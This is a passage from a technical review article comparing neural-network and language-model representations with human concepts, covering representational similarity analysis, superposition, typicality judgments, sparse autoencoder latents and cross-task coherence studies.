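Braun and colleagues then varied the weights at random within each class and compared pairs of networks. RSA scores involving a least-squares network rose and fell unpredictably, even when both networks computed the same function. Scores between minimum-norm networks stayed constant, but networks from the two minimum-norm classes did not fully match each other, even when they computed the same function. Researchers also often compare networks by using linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's. In this experiment, how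 well the regression predicted activations depended mainly on the two networks' classes and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

### Which pressures tie representation to task

Noise in the weights favours minimum representation-norm solutions, which all have the same similarity matrix. Large weights in W₂ magnify the effect of errors in W₁, and large hidden activations magnify the effect of errors in W₂. For suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is a constant plus a multiple of ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the sum that minimum representation-norm solutions minimise. With the penguin and the bat as training inputs, this sum is 4 for the balanced network and about 200 for the lopsided one.

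Noise in the inputs does not distinguish the two networks, because the loss it adds is proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², which is the same for both. Generalisation error is also the same, because the networks give the same answer to every input, including new ones. A network that performs well on unfamiliar or noisy examples may therefore have a hidden geometry unrelated to the task.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, also favours small-norm solutions. Braun and colleagues suggest that such pressures may explain why separate systems develop similar representations, but caution against assuming this without evidence for the systems in question.

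No one has a complete description of the solutions for nonlinear networks, so the researchers tested examples. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units (units that output zero when their total input is negative) to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The altered network still put every training image in the same class as before, though its exact outputs may have changed.

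Other changes left the outputs exactly the same. The researchers multiplied a unit's incoming weights by a constant and divided its outgoing weights by the same constant, added units with no outgoing weights, or duplicated units and halved the outgoing weights of each copy. These changes could also remove the task's structure from the similarity matrix. As in the linear case, the altered networks were as accurate as the originals on new images and as robust to noise in the images. Their performance fell faster when the researchers added noise to the weights, although duplication did less damage than the other changes because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

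### Two networks that draw the same skull

Braun and colleagues deliberately built their unusual networks, whereas *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that arrived at the same output through different kinds of learning. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. Running either network on every pixel draws a skull, and the two skulls look the same. One network comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Kumar and colleagues trained the other, which has the same architecture, from random weights to reproduce the Picbreeder skull. They used gradient descent, the standard method of changing weights in small steps to reduce error.

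Since the only inputs are pixel positions, a picture can also show how a hidden unit responds to every possible input. In the Picbreeder network, these pictures become symmetrical in the early layers, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the pictures show a patchwork of irregular shapes throughout the hidden layers, and the two sides of the skull match only at the output.

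Kumar and colleagues call the patchwork a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that separate mechanisms handle a single regularity that one mechanism could handle, such as the symmetry of the face, and "entangled" means that features that ought to vary independently affect one another. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such representations in both large and small models.

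Changing the weights can reveal different internal representations in networks with the same output. Varying one weight in the Picbreeder network opens the skull's mouth, and varying another makes the skull wink. In the other network, changing any weight distorts the picture in ways meaningless to a viewer. The same test would distinguish the balanced network from the lopsided one. Adding 0.1 to the second diagonal entry of W₁ raises the second output by 10 per cent in the balanced network and doubles it in the lopsided one.

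Kumar and colleagues consider it unlikely that rotating the hidden activations would turn the patchwork into tidy features, because the patterns contain so much fine detail unrelated to the skull. The disorder also remained when they looked at the activations along their main directions of variation, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that does not depend on choosing the right units. These checks make it much less plausible that the patchwork only looks disorderly because it is in the wrong coordinates, though they don't rule out every possible change of coordinates.

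The comparison gives the Picbreeder network an advantage. Visitors to Picbreeder chose among mutated pictures over many generations, so they favoured networks in which a small change to the weights produced something interesting. Such a network should respond well to small changes. The comparison still shows that the same architecture can produce the same picture in two very different ways, and that gradient descent did not find the orderly one.

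The evidence for large language models is much thinner. Kumar and colleagues report that in all three trials, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly totalled 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but gave the wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They acknowledge that such failures become harder to find as models improve, but argue that the fracture may persist in the models' internal representations. If so, behaviour alone will not show whether it is there. Evidence that language models use different mechanisms for one task would be more direct.

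Two later papers examine whether these hidden differences have consequences. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) studied how networks that fit the same data behave when training continues. For one task, the function y = |x|, they built a network by hand that computes k|x|, with a single weight k setting the slope on both sides, and compared it with networks trained from scratch. They then repeatedly trained each network on positive inputs only, first towards a different slope and then back to the original. The hand-built network retained the function for negative inputs much better than the trained networks did. The skull-type networks from Picbreeder also forgot less than their trained equivalents.

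This benefit depends on the new data, because training can break even the orderly representation if the new slope is too far from the old one or the data are not symmetrical. Lehman and Stanley also point out that data seldom fit only one orderly representation. Between −1 and 1, |x| matches part of a repeating triangular wave, and a network organised around the wave would extend the pattern differently. A representation can therefore be orderly and still be built on a concept that people would not have chosen.

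In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried to obtain more orderly representations with gradient descent. They trained a second network to compress and rebuild the main network's hidden activations, and rewarded the main network when its activations were easy to compress and rebuild. On a picture of a butterfly, the method produced hidden patterns that followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely, with almost no change in the output. They also tried it on division modulo 97 (division on a clock with 97 hours), a problem on which small language-model-style networks typically memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the added reward, the typical network reached 99 per cent accuracy on new problems in about one-twelfth as many training steps, though this count leaves out the work of training the second network. These results suggest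 that ordinary training produced the disorder in the skull network and that a different objective can reduce it.

### Symmetries in the inputs

Networks can also have different similarity matrices because their inputs have no natural starting point. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) begins with four units that respond to directions on a circle. Each unit responds most strongly to one direction and less to directions further away, reaching zero at 90 degrees. The four peak directions are 90 degrees apart, but the whole set can be rotated by any angle φ.

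The network receives four stimuli, the directions north, east, south and west. If its units prefer exactly those directions, each stimulus activates one unit, and the similarity between north and east is zero. If every preferred direction shifts by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two units at a strength of 0.71 each. North and east then have one active unit in common, so their similarity is 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5. For a shift of φ between 0 and 90 degrees, the similarity is sin φ cos φ. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly for any φ.

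This change is much smaller than the ones that produced the elephants, since it only alters which stimulus gets which response. It also makes small-norm solutions less reassuring than they seemed. When Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained nonlinear networks on data of this kind with weight decay, the networks did not settle on one angle, and the similarity matrix drifted as training continued.

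The effect shrinks as more units cover the circle. When each unit responds to half the circle, similarity can vary by up to 0.5 with four units, about 0.10 with eight and about 0.02 with sixteen. Large networks can still show the effect, because narrower responses restore it and training can leave few distinct units. In one run, 15 units ended up aligned in only four directions. Adding a penalty on activity, to imitate the energy neurons use to fire, silenced all but four of the 15.

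The researchers also trained 1,000 networks to compress and rebuild 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Among the networks with 15 active units, the starting angle strongly affected how similarly a network represented two images 25 degrees apart, but had no clear effect on how well it rebuilt them. The researchers then compared the networks using centred kernel alignment, a close relative of RSA. Networks with starting angles further apart scored as less similar (a correlation of −0.91).

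The two networks are equivalent only for tasks in which no angle is special. Photographs of everyday objects usually have a right way up, so this symmetry may matter less for comparisons with people. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that similarity also varied with rotation in three standard vision models, but they do not claim that those differences are irrelevant to what the models do. They also do not argue against using similarity matrices, which may be the right tool for studying how a network arranges its code.

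### Whether trained networks converge

It is mathematically possible for networks with the same outputs to have very different internal representations. But real networks come from a narrow range of architectures, data and training methods, and may end up with similar representations. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that the representations of different models converge on a shared structure as the models grow more capable. If this is right, very different representations behind the same outputs are rare in practice, and a similarity score measures something stable about trained models in general.

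Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared the internal representations of 16 language models, from older text encoders and GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They gave each model the same sentences, took vectors from its second-to-last layer and compared the models' similarity matrices. On ordinary web text, the average correlation between two models was about 0.53. Independent random geometries would give a correlation near zero, so the models' representations clearly have a good deal in common.

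This agreement was much weaker among sentences that were close together. Wu and Khosla recalculated the correlation using only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest neighbours. It fell to about 0.10 when they counted the nearest 0.5 per cent of sentences as neighbours, and was about 0.31 when they counted the nearest 20 per cent. The lowest figure probably understates local agreement, because the method includes any pair that is close in either model, and pairs that are close in one but distant in the other pull the correlation down. A second version, which avoids this problem by giving each pair a weight that falls with its distance in both models, also showed less agreement among nearby sentences.

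Local disagreements matter for concepts. Model A's mistake about the robin and the bat was a local disagreement, and the overall correlation stayed high despite it.

Wu and Khosla also looked for what the agreement depends on. They gave one model the original sentences and compared its similarities with those from a second model that had received altered versions:

- Paraphrasing the sentences reduced the correlation only from 0.47 to 0.44.
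- Scrambling the words reduced it to 0.22, so the agreement does not come from vocabulary alone.
- Changing the logic, for instance from "nobody is riding" to "a person is riding", reduced it from 0.43 to 0.18 on a different set of sentences.
- Swapping who did what to whom made almost no difference. "The president advised the doctor" could replace "The doctor advised the president" with little effect on the score.

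The last result shows that a score can be high despite insensitivity to a distinction any reader would notice. The models may still represent the distinction in a way that has little effect on the distances.

When both models received lists of invented words, their correlation was still 0.31. People have no concepts for these words, so some of what the models share must come from another source, perhaps spelling or how they divide text into pieces.

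Model size seems to affect overall geometry less than the hypothesis suggests. Wu and Khosla cite 2026 work by Fabian Gröger and colleagues, who corrected for the effects of vector length and of choosing the best-matching layers. After these corrections, overall similarity between models largely stopped increasing with capability, although agreement about which items were neighbours still increased. That increase is compatible with local agreement still being low.

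The convergence reply is therefore partly right, because trained language models have far more similar representations than the mathematics requires. But these 16 models do not compute the same function, so the study cannot establish how closely a model's function constrains its representations in practice. The study also includes no human data, and models that agree with one another could all differ from people in the same way.

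### How superposition lowers similarity scores

Two networks can represent the same things and still get a low alignment score. Networks can store more features than they have units by letting features share units, which is called superposition. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write this as y = Az, where z lists the values of n features, y lists the activations of m units, and m is smaller than n. With three features and two units, the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so at least two unrelated features must overlap. Which ones overlap may vary from one training run to the next.

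As a result, two networks can contain exactly the same features and have different similarity matrices. If the features are uncorrelated, the RSA score is approximately

Tr(G_a G_b) / √(Tr(G_a²) Tr(G_b²)), with G = AᵀA for each network

The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula no longer contains the feature values, so the score depends only on how the two networks compress the features. For independent random compressions with normally distributed entries, the expected score is roughly m/(m + n + 1). Two networks that each compress the same 1,000 features (n) into 100 units (m) would score about 0.09, and with 500 units each, about 0.33.

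Scores can rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. In simulations, two networks that shared only some of their features sometimes scored higher than two that shared all of them, because the second pair was more heavily compressed. Liu and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why larger models seem more alike, since they have more units and need less compression.

The features can often still be recovered. If only a few are active at a time and there are enough units, a result from compressed sensing guarantees that their original values can be reconstructed exactly. Liu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to do this on simulated data. Agreement returned almost to 1 when the autoencoders were trained with the true features, and most of the lost agreement was recovered when they were trained on the activations alone.

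Their test on real vision models, DINO and CLIP, is less convincing. One model's latents were usually better than its raw activations at predicting the other model's activations, as the theory suggests. But the researchers had trained the two models' autoencoders together, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's latents, which would tend to improve the latents' predictions even without superposition. They also assume that different networks compress their features in unrelated ways, though they mention evidence from visual neuroscience that some prominent features reliably have their own neurons.

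Superposition may not explain the low local agreement between language models. Liu and colleagues expect compression to distort distances between dissimilar items more than it disturbs local neighbourhoods, but Wu and Khosla found the weakest agreement among nearby sentences.

To find what networks have in common, Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the features that sparse autoencoders recover from them. This avoids one source of error but relies on the autoencoders finding the right features. As they acknowledge, sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, so two sets of latents may differ even when they describe the same network.

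## Typicality in language models

Wu and Khosla found that language models are more alike in how they arrange sentences broadly than in which sentences they place close together. Comparisons between models and people show a similar pattern for everyday categories. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) report in *From Tokens to Thoughts* that models' word vectors separate birds from furniture roughly as people do, but barely reflect which birds people find typical. They conclude that models compress their concepts aggressively while people keep nuance. The evidence for compression is weak, and a poor match between a model's vectors and human typicality judgments does not show how well the same model would rate typicality if asked.

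### Category boundaries and typicality scores

The human data come from three classic psychology studies, two by Eleanor Rosch (1973 and 1975) and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978). Together they contain ratings of how typical 1,049 items are of their categories, of which there are 34. For example, an orange is rated a very typical fruit and a squash a poor example of one. Shani and colleagues compared these data with vectors from more than 40 models of up to 72 billion parameters. They left out closed models such as GPT-5 because outsiders cannot read those models' vectors.

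They used two kinds of vector. A static embedding is the fixed list of numbers a model looks up for a word before it processes any context. A contextual embedding comes from a later layer, after the model has processed the word in a sentence, in this case "This is a robin."

To test category boundaries, they grouped the vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and asked for as many clusters as there were human categories. They then scored the match with adjusted mutual information (AMI). Mutual information measures how much an item's cluster reveals about its human category. Even random clusters reveal something by luck, so AMI subtracts the amount expected by chance:

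AMI = (I(U; V) − E) / (½(H(U) + H(V)) − E)

Here U is the set of human categories, V is the set of clusters, and I(U; V) is their mutual information. H is the average number of bits needed to specify which group an item belongs to. E is the average mutual information for random clusters of the same sizes.

A robin, a penguin, a chair and a table can be split into two pairs in three ways. The correct split shares 1 bit of information with the human categories and the other two share none, so E is 1/3. The correct split scores (1 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3), or 1, and each wrong split scores (0 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3), or −0.5. A program that picked splits at random would average zero.

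Shani and colleagues report an average AMI of about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models 100 times its size. The static average is doubtful because the paper's appendix lists no static score above 0.29 for any model on any dataset, and several large Llama models score close to zero. The best-layer average doesn't have this problem, though choosing the best of many layers by the same score inflates it somewhat.

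Typicality was measured by the cosine between each item's vector and the vector for its category name, such as *robin* and *bird*. These cosines were then compared with the human ratings using Spearman's correlation.

| Static embeddings | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
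| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Most of the correlations were below 0.2. Word2vec, a method from 2013 that produces only word vectors, did better than every large text generator. Contextual processing did not generally improve the correlations. At the layer where BERT-large's clusters best matched human categories, its typicality correlations were −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03.

The paper is unclear about what these numbers measure. The main text describes similarity to the category name, but the appendix describes similarity to the centre of a cluster. The appendix also states that higher human scores mean *less* typical items, in which case a model that agreed with people would get a negative correlation. Presumably the researchers reversed one of the scales.

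The choice between a category's name and its centre matters because the vector for *bird* also reflects phrases such as "early bird". *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) represents a moral category by the average activation of the members that people rated most typical, rather than by its name, and scores other members by how close they are to that average. The drawback is that the human ratings then help to determine the model scores they are compared with.

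### Whether models compress more than people

The claim about compression comes from a third score, which Shani and colleagues call L:

L = I(X; C) + β · D

The first term is the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about which item it is:

I(X; C) = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂ n_c

where N is the number of items and n_c the number in cluster c. For eight items, this is 0 bits if they are all in one cluster, 1 bit if they form two clusters of four, and 3 bits if each has its own. The second term, D, is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its cluster, and β sets how much that distance counts (1 in the main analysis). A low L means few, tight groups.

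Clusters of the models' vectors had a lower L than the human categories, whatever the number of clusters. Shani and colleagues infer that models favour statistical efficiency, and that human concepts look inefficient because they preserve detail that people need for flexible reasoning.

The comparison favours the models because k-means searches for the clusters with the smallest D, and nobody chose the human categories that way. The psychology studies contain no vectors, so the distances for the human categories presumably come from a model, though Shani and colleagues do not specify which. If so, they are testing whether human categories are tighter in a model's own space than the tightest groups an algorithm can find there.

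Model A, a toy network, placed the robin closer to the bat than to the penguin, even though robins and penguins are both birds. Its vectors were (2, 1, 3) for the robin, (2, 0, 3) for the bat and (0, 1, 3) for the penguin.

| | Human categories | K-means clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | robin and penguin; bat | robin and bat; penguin |
| I(X; C) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| L | 1.6 | 1.1 |

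K-means gets the better score because it repeats the model's mistake. Its clusters would probably also have a lower L than the ordinary categories if the vectors came entirely from people, like the dimensions that Zheng and colleagues fitted to odd-one-out choices. In that case, the lower score could not reflect a difference between people and models. K-means ignores the first term of L, so its advantage is not guaranteed, but it is large enough to make the result uninformative about human nuance.

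Shani and colleagues also found no clear relation between L and scores on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge (a correlation of −0.20 across 13 models). From this they suggest that human inefficiency reflects flexibility, but they did not measure flexibility in people or models. The result is equally consistent with L capturing little of practical importance.

Other researchers describe human categories as efficient. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) conclude that the principle that makes human categories efficient can also produce human-aligned categories in language models. Some of the models they tested ended up with overly simple categories instead, so the results partly support the compression claim.

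The two papers disagree partly because they mean different things by efficiency. Zaslavsky's earlier work on colour names used the information bottleneck, which looks for categories Z that minimise

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

where Y is whatever the categories have to convey, such as which colour a speaker has in mind. Shani and colleagues had no such Y and used tightness in vector space in its place. A category can be spread out in a model's vector space and still be very good at telling a listener what they need to know.

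### Sparse autoencoder latents

Cosine similarity might miss typicality because a raw vector mixes many features. If sparse autoencoders separate those features, their latents could match human categories better. In August 2026, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by repeating the analysis with latents. Their main results are for Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, but they found broadly similar patterns in models of up to 27 billion parameters.

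For each word, they listed the latents that were active at all, and measured the similarity of two words by the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index is the number of latents active for both words divided by the number active for either. If *robin* activates latents for bird, animal, flying and small, and *penguin* activates latents for bird, animal, swimming and cold, they share two of the six latents, so the index is 0.33.

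The latents matched human categories no better than the dense vectors did, and the best AMI from latents was usually below the best from dense vectors. Correlations with human typicality judgements were around zero in most categories. The similarities from latents were closer to the model's own cosines than to human judgements.

The Jaccard index is poorly suited to measuring typicality, however, because it ignores how strongly a latent is active. Suppose the bird latent has a value of 5 for *robin* and 1 for *penguin*. That difference could reflect typicality, but the index counts the latent as active in both cases. The result therefore rules out a simple match between typicality and the number of shared latents, but it doesn't test whether typicality is related to how strongly those latents are active.

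Bolik and colleagues then tested whether the latents for a noun survive when a compatible adjective is added. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if latents worked like items on a list of properties, *yellow shovel* should keep the shovel latents and add some for yellow. They wrote 200 sequences in which a noun gained up to five adjectives, one at a time. At each step they looked only at activations on the noun itself and calculated the share of its original latents that had disappeared:

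R = |S₀ \ S_k| / |S₀|

S₀ is the set of latents active for the bare noun, and S_k is the set active for the noun preceded by k adjectives. The backslash means "in the first set but not the second". If 100 latents are active for *shovel* and 70 of them remain active for *yellow shovel*, R is 30 per cent.

The loss was typically between 20 and 60 per cent for one to five adjectives, and it grew as adjectives were added. It was also often larger in deeper layers. The method does not inevitably cause such losses. In an artificial setting where the researchers knew the true features and combined them by addition, autoencoders with enough latents mostly kept the latents for both features.

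In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of the lost latents had been active earlier in the computation. Of these, about 80 per cent had values near zero on the noun at the layer where they disappeared, so they had faded below the threshold for counting as active. Few had become strongly negative. A count that treats each latent as either active or inactive can exaggerate this fading.

Autoencoders designed to reduce absorption, in which a *yellow shovel* latent would take over from the *shovel* latent, showed broadly the same losses as other kinds. This suggests that absorption doesn't explain the losses. Some of the loss may come from the noun's position rather than the adjective's meaning, since each added word moves the noun later in the sentence.

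Many of the original latents stayed active, and nobody intervened on the lost ones to see whether they mattered, so the test does not show that the model stops representing the shovel as a shovel. The loss is still a practical problem for interpretability, because someone who identifies a concept's latents from a single word cannot rely on finding the same set when the word appears in a longer phrase.

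### Asking models for typicality ratings

A language model's layers multiply vectors by learned matrices before comparing them, which can give some directions a lot of weight and others almost none. So a model asked how typical a robin is does not have to compute the cosine between *robin* and *bird*.

Suppose each word has two numbers, and only the second concerns typicality:

- bird (5, 1)
- robin (3, 2)
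- penguin (5, 0.5)

The cosine with *bird* is 0.92 for the robin and 0.995 for the penguin, so by this measure the penguin is the more typical bird. A later layer that used only the second number in each vector would rank them correctly. Low cosine correlations are therefore evidence about how a model's raw vectors are arranged, but only weak evidence about whether the model has or can use information on typicality.

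Some researchers have tested typicality using the probabilities that models assign to text. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) tested sentences such as "football is a sport" and found positive but modest correlations with human ratings. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) found that models' probabilities were significantly correlated with typicality in nearly all the categories from Rosch's 1975 study. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested, in Italian, whether models gave a higher probability to a sentence about an example people often named than to one about an example they rarely named. The models did better when the two examples differed more. These tests measure what a model does more directly than cosines do, but a sentence can also be probable just because it contains common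 words.

The correlations are higher when researchers ask the model directly for typicality ratings. Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, told GPT-4o-mini to answer as a 35-year-old from a given country, explained what typicality is, and asked for ratings from 1 to 10. They averaged ten ratings for each item. Across eight categories, the mean correlation with human data was 0.69 in English and 0.74 in French. It was lower in German (0.46) and Spanish (0.44), and only 0.17 in Portuguese, though the Portuguese human data came from children.

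*Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4* reports a similar success with longer texts. GPT-4 rated how typical books were of their genres and how typical politicians' tweets were of their parties. Its ratings agreed with people's at least as well as those from the best previous measure, which required researchers to give a language model extra training.

The correlation of 0.69 and the correlations below 0.2 come from different models and different kinds of human data, so comparing them does not establish that models contain far more information about typicality than their vectors suggest. Shani and colleagues used ratings, whereas Gupta and colleagues used lists, in which an item counts as typical if many people name it when asked for examples of the category.

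The gap is smaller in a fairer comparison. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Vemuri and colleagues that used the same English lists and found correlations above 0.40 for several models, including GloVe, which, like word2vec, provides only word vectors. This comparison is still imperfect because the earlier study covered 27 categories and the later one covered eight.

Direct ratings can also overstate what a model has learned about a category. Gupta and colleagues' prompt included the robin and the penguin, which are textbook examples of typicality. The model's training data might also have included published lists of typical items. Either could improve the model's ratings even if its representation of birds had no graded structure.

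The best test would compare a model's typicality ratings with its own vectors for the same items. Du and colleagues made this kind of comparison using odd-one-out choices instead of ratings, and found a large gap for Qwen2-VL but almost none for Llama 3.1. A gap for typicality is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown. A probe trained on human typicality ratings could show whether the vectors contain typicality information, and an intervention on the vectors could show whether the model uses that information when it gives a rating.

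### Ratings and similarity structure in figurative language

*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) seems to show a gap of this kind within the same models. They appear to agree well with people in their ratings but less well in their representations. The researchers asked 211 students and several models to rate 240 sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether the sentence was sarcastic or concerning. The sentences included plain statements, idioms, jokes, sarcasm and Gen Z slang, and half were altered to remove the relevant quality, as in "eat the bullet" for "bite the bullet".

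The researchers compared people and models in two ways. For what they call surface-level similarity, they averaged the ratings within each type of sentence and correlated the averages. For representational similarity, they treated the 40 ratings of a sentence as a vector, calculated the distance between every pair of sentences, and correlated the resulting matrices using RSA. Both scores are behavioural measures, because they are calculated from the same ratings and not from the models' activations.

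| Second version of the prompt | Surface-level similarity | Representational similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The first score was higher for all four models, but with the first version of the prompt, Llama's first score was lower than its second (0.31 versus 0.49). Agreement with people tended to be weaker for idioms, jokes and slang than for plain or emotional sentences. Larger Gemma models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

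Averaging could account for much of the gap. Suppose people rate one sentence 8 for sarcasm and another 2, while a model rates both 5. Both sets of ratings average 5, but the two sentences are 6 points apart for people and identical for the model. Comparing distances shows errors about single sentences that are lost in the averages. The study is therefore useful evidence that a model can get a category right overall while missing differences within it, much as Shani and colleagues found with vectors. It does not support the researchers' suggestion that similar outputs come from different underlying representations, because they examined only outputs.

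In a follow-up, *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?*, Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) took internal activations from two smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, for 20 plain sentences and 20 idioms. At each layer, they trained a probe to tell the two kinds apart using 15 of the activations. In Llama, the probe's accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent (39 of the 40 sentences) in the later layers. In Gemma, it was highest at the input, at 85 per cent, and fell to about chance by the last layer.

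The Gemma result suggests that the probe was not detecting idiomatic meaning. The meaning of "bite the bullet" depends on the words together, and at the input the model has not yet combined information from different words. The probe must have used features of the individual words, such as the informal vocabulary of many idioms. The same cues could have contributed to the high score in Llama.

The follow-up cannot show where the disagreement about figurative language arises, because it did not compare activations with human similarity judgements and did not use the models that had given the ratings. A model might represent two idioms much as people do but lose the difference between them when it converts that representation into a rating from 1 to 10, or its representation might never have included the difference.

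## Testing one concept through several tasks

The figurative-language ratings came from a single task, so researchers can't tell how much they reflect the model's representations and how much they reflect the step that turns those representations into an answer. Several tasks about the same concepts give better evidence because that step differs from task to task. Suppose all of a model's behaviour depends on one structure, in which robins are close to penguins. The model should then list many of the same features for both birds, rate them as similar, and choose them as the most similar pair from robin, penguin and bat. Researchers can estimate the structure separately from each task and check whether the estimates match. A model could score well on one task because of a habit that suits that task, but such a habit is less likely to explain matching estimates from all three.

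Agreement could still arise without a shared structure. A program might hold a separate table of memorised human answers for each task, and the tables would agree because the people who supplied the answers had consistent concepts. Networks with the same outputs can also differ internally, so agreement across any number of tasks doesn't show what form the structure takes. Disagreement is more informative because it is evidence against a single structure that the model uses reliably in every task. The model may use different structures for different tasks, or it may have one structure and be bad at turning it into answers on some of them.

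### Tools and reptiles

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, compared people with GPT-3 in this way. They chose 30 items, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians, and used three tasks:

- For feature listing, they took data from an earlier study in which Belgian students listed features of each item in Dutch and four raters judged which features applied to which items.
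- For triplets, 18 American online workers made 3,600 choices about which of two words was closer in meaning to a third.
- For similarity ratings, ten online workers rated all 435 pairs of items from 1 to 7.

GPT-3 did its own version of each task. It listed 580 features, then answered 17,400 yes-or-no questions about whether each item had each feature. The researchers used the results of each task to build a three-dimensional map of the items. To compare two maps, they rotated and rescaled one to fit the other, then calculated the squared Procrustes correlation, which is the share of variation the two have in common.

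| | People's features | People's triplets | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's features | – | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| People's triplets | 0.96 | – | 0.72 |
| GPT-3's features | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3's triplets | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3's ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

The three human maps agreed well, although the participants differed in language and country. GPT-3's features and triplets agreed at 0.72, but its ratings shared less than half their variation with either. Suresh and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may lack the common core that, in some theories of human memory, underlies everything a person does with a concept. GPT-3's vector for a word depends on context, so a new prompt may change how the model organises the same concepts.

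The results support a narrower conclusion, that only GPT-3's ratings were out of line. Its 0.72 equals the lowest figure between two human maps, and its features matched people's ratings slightly better than people's own features did. The human ratings came from ten people, whereas GPT-3 apparently gave one whole number for each pair, which makes its map coarser. A model with one good structure and an unreliable way of giving ratings could produce this pattern.

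The choice of items also makes high agreement fairly easy to reach. Of the 435 pairs, 225 pair a tool with a reptile or amphibian, so a map that did little more than separate the two groups could score well. Some triplet questions had no sensible answer, such as whether an anvil is more like a caiman or a tortoise. Others exposed clear errors, as when two smaller models from Google's Flan family matched a shovel with an alligator rather than a spanner.

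Suresh and colleagues also had some models reason step by step. This brought the models' maps closer to people's, but it made only some models more coherent across tasks, and none as coherent as people. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so these results are a starting point for research and not a guide to current systems.

### What makes a model choose as people do

Members of the same group went on to ask which properties of a model predict human-like choices. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave the triplet task to 77 open models with between 100 million and 42 billion parameters. The items were 128 objects from THINGS. Each model answered 35,000 questions, comfortably more than the 128 × 30 × log₂ 128, or about 26,900, that the researchers estimated they needed for a 30-dimensional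 map. They fitted each model's map to one derived from the 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices and calculated

R² = 1 − (squared error left after fitting) / (total squared variation in the human map)

They looked at each factor alone and then used a regression to estimate its contribution with the others held constant.

| Factor | Correlation with R² | Regression coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | positive (yes/no factor) | 0.13 |
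| Width of the feed-forward layers | 0.40 | 0.049 |
| Width of the model's main vectors | 0.54 | 0.048 |
| Context length | 0.35 | 0.042 |
| Number of parameters | 0.45 | not significant |
| Amount of training text | 0.33 | not significant |
| Number of attention heads | 0.52 | −0.045 |
| Training on images as well as text | none (yes/no factor) | −0.102 |

Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, was the strongest predictor. The abstract also lists larger attention heads as a factor, but they had no significant effect in the regression. Instruction tuning was again a strong predictor when the researchers repeated the study with 213 emotion words. These results are correlational, because nobody trained models that differed in only one factor.

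It is also unclear whether instruction tuning reorganises a model's concepts or only helps the model answer the question it was asked. FastText's high score makes the second explanation more plausible. FastText is an older method that produces word vectors and takes no instructions, so the researchers used its vectors directly and no answering step could go wrong. GPT-5.4, by contrast, agreed with people less than some open models that do much worse on standard benchmarks.

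Agreement was higher for items that people consider typical of their category, and lower for words with several meanings. Because the study used only triplets, it cannot show whether newer models are more coherent across tasks than GPT-3.

### The argument about potemkin understanding

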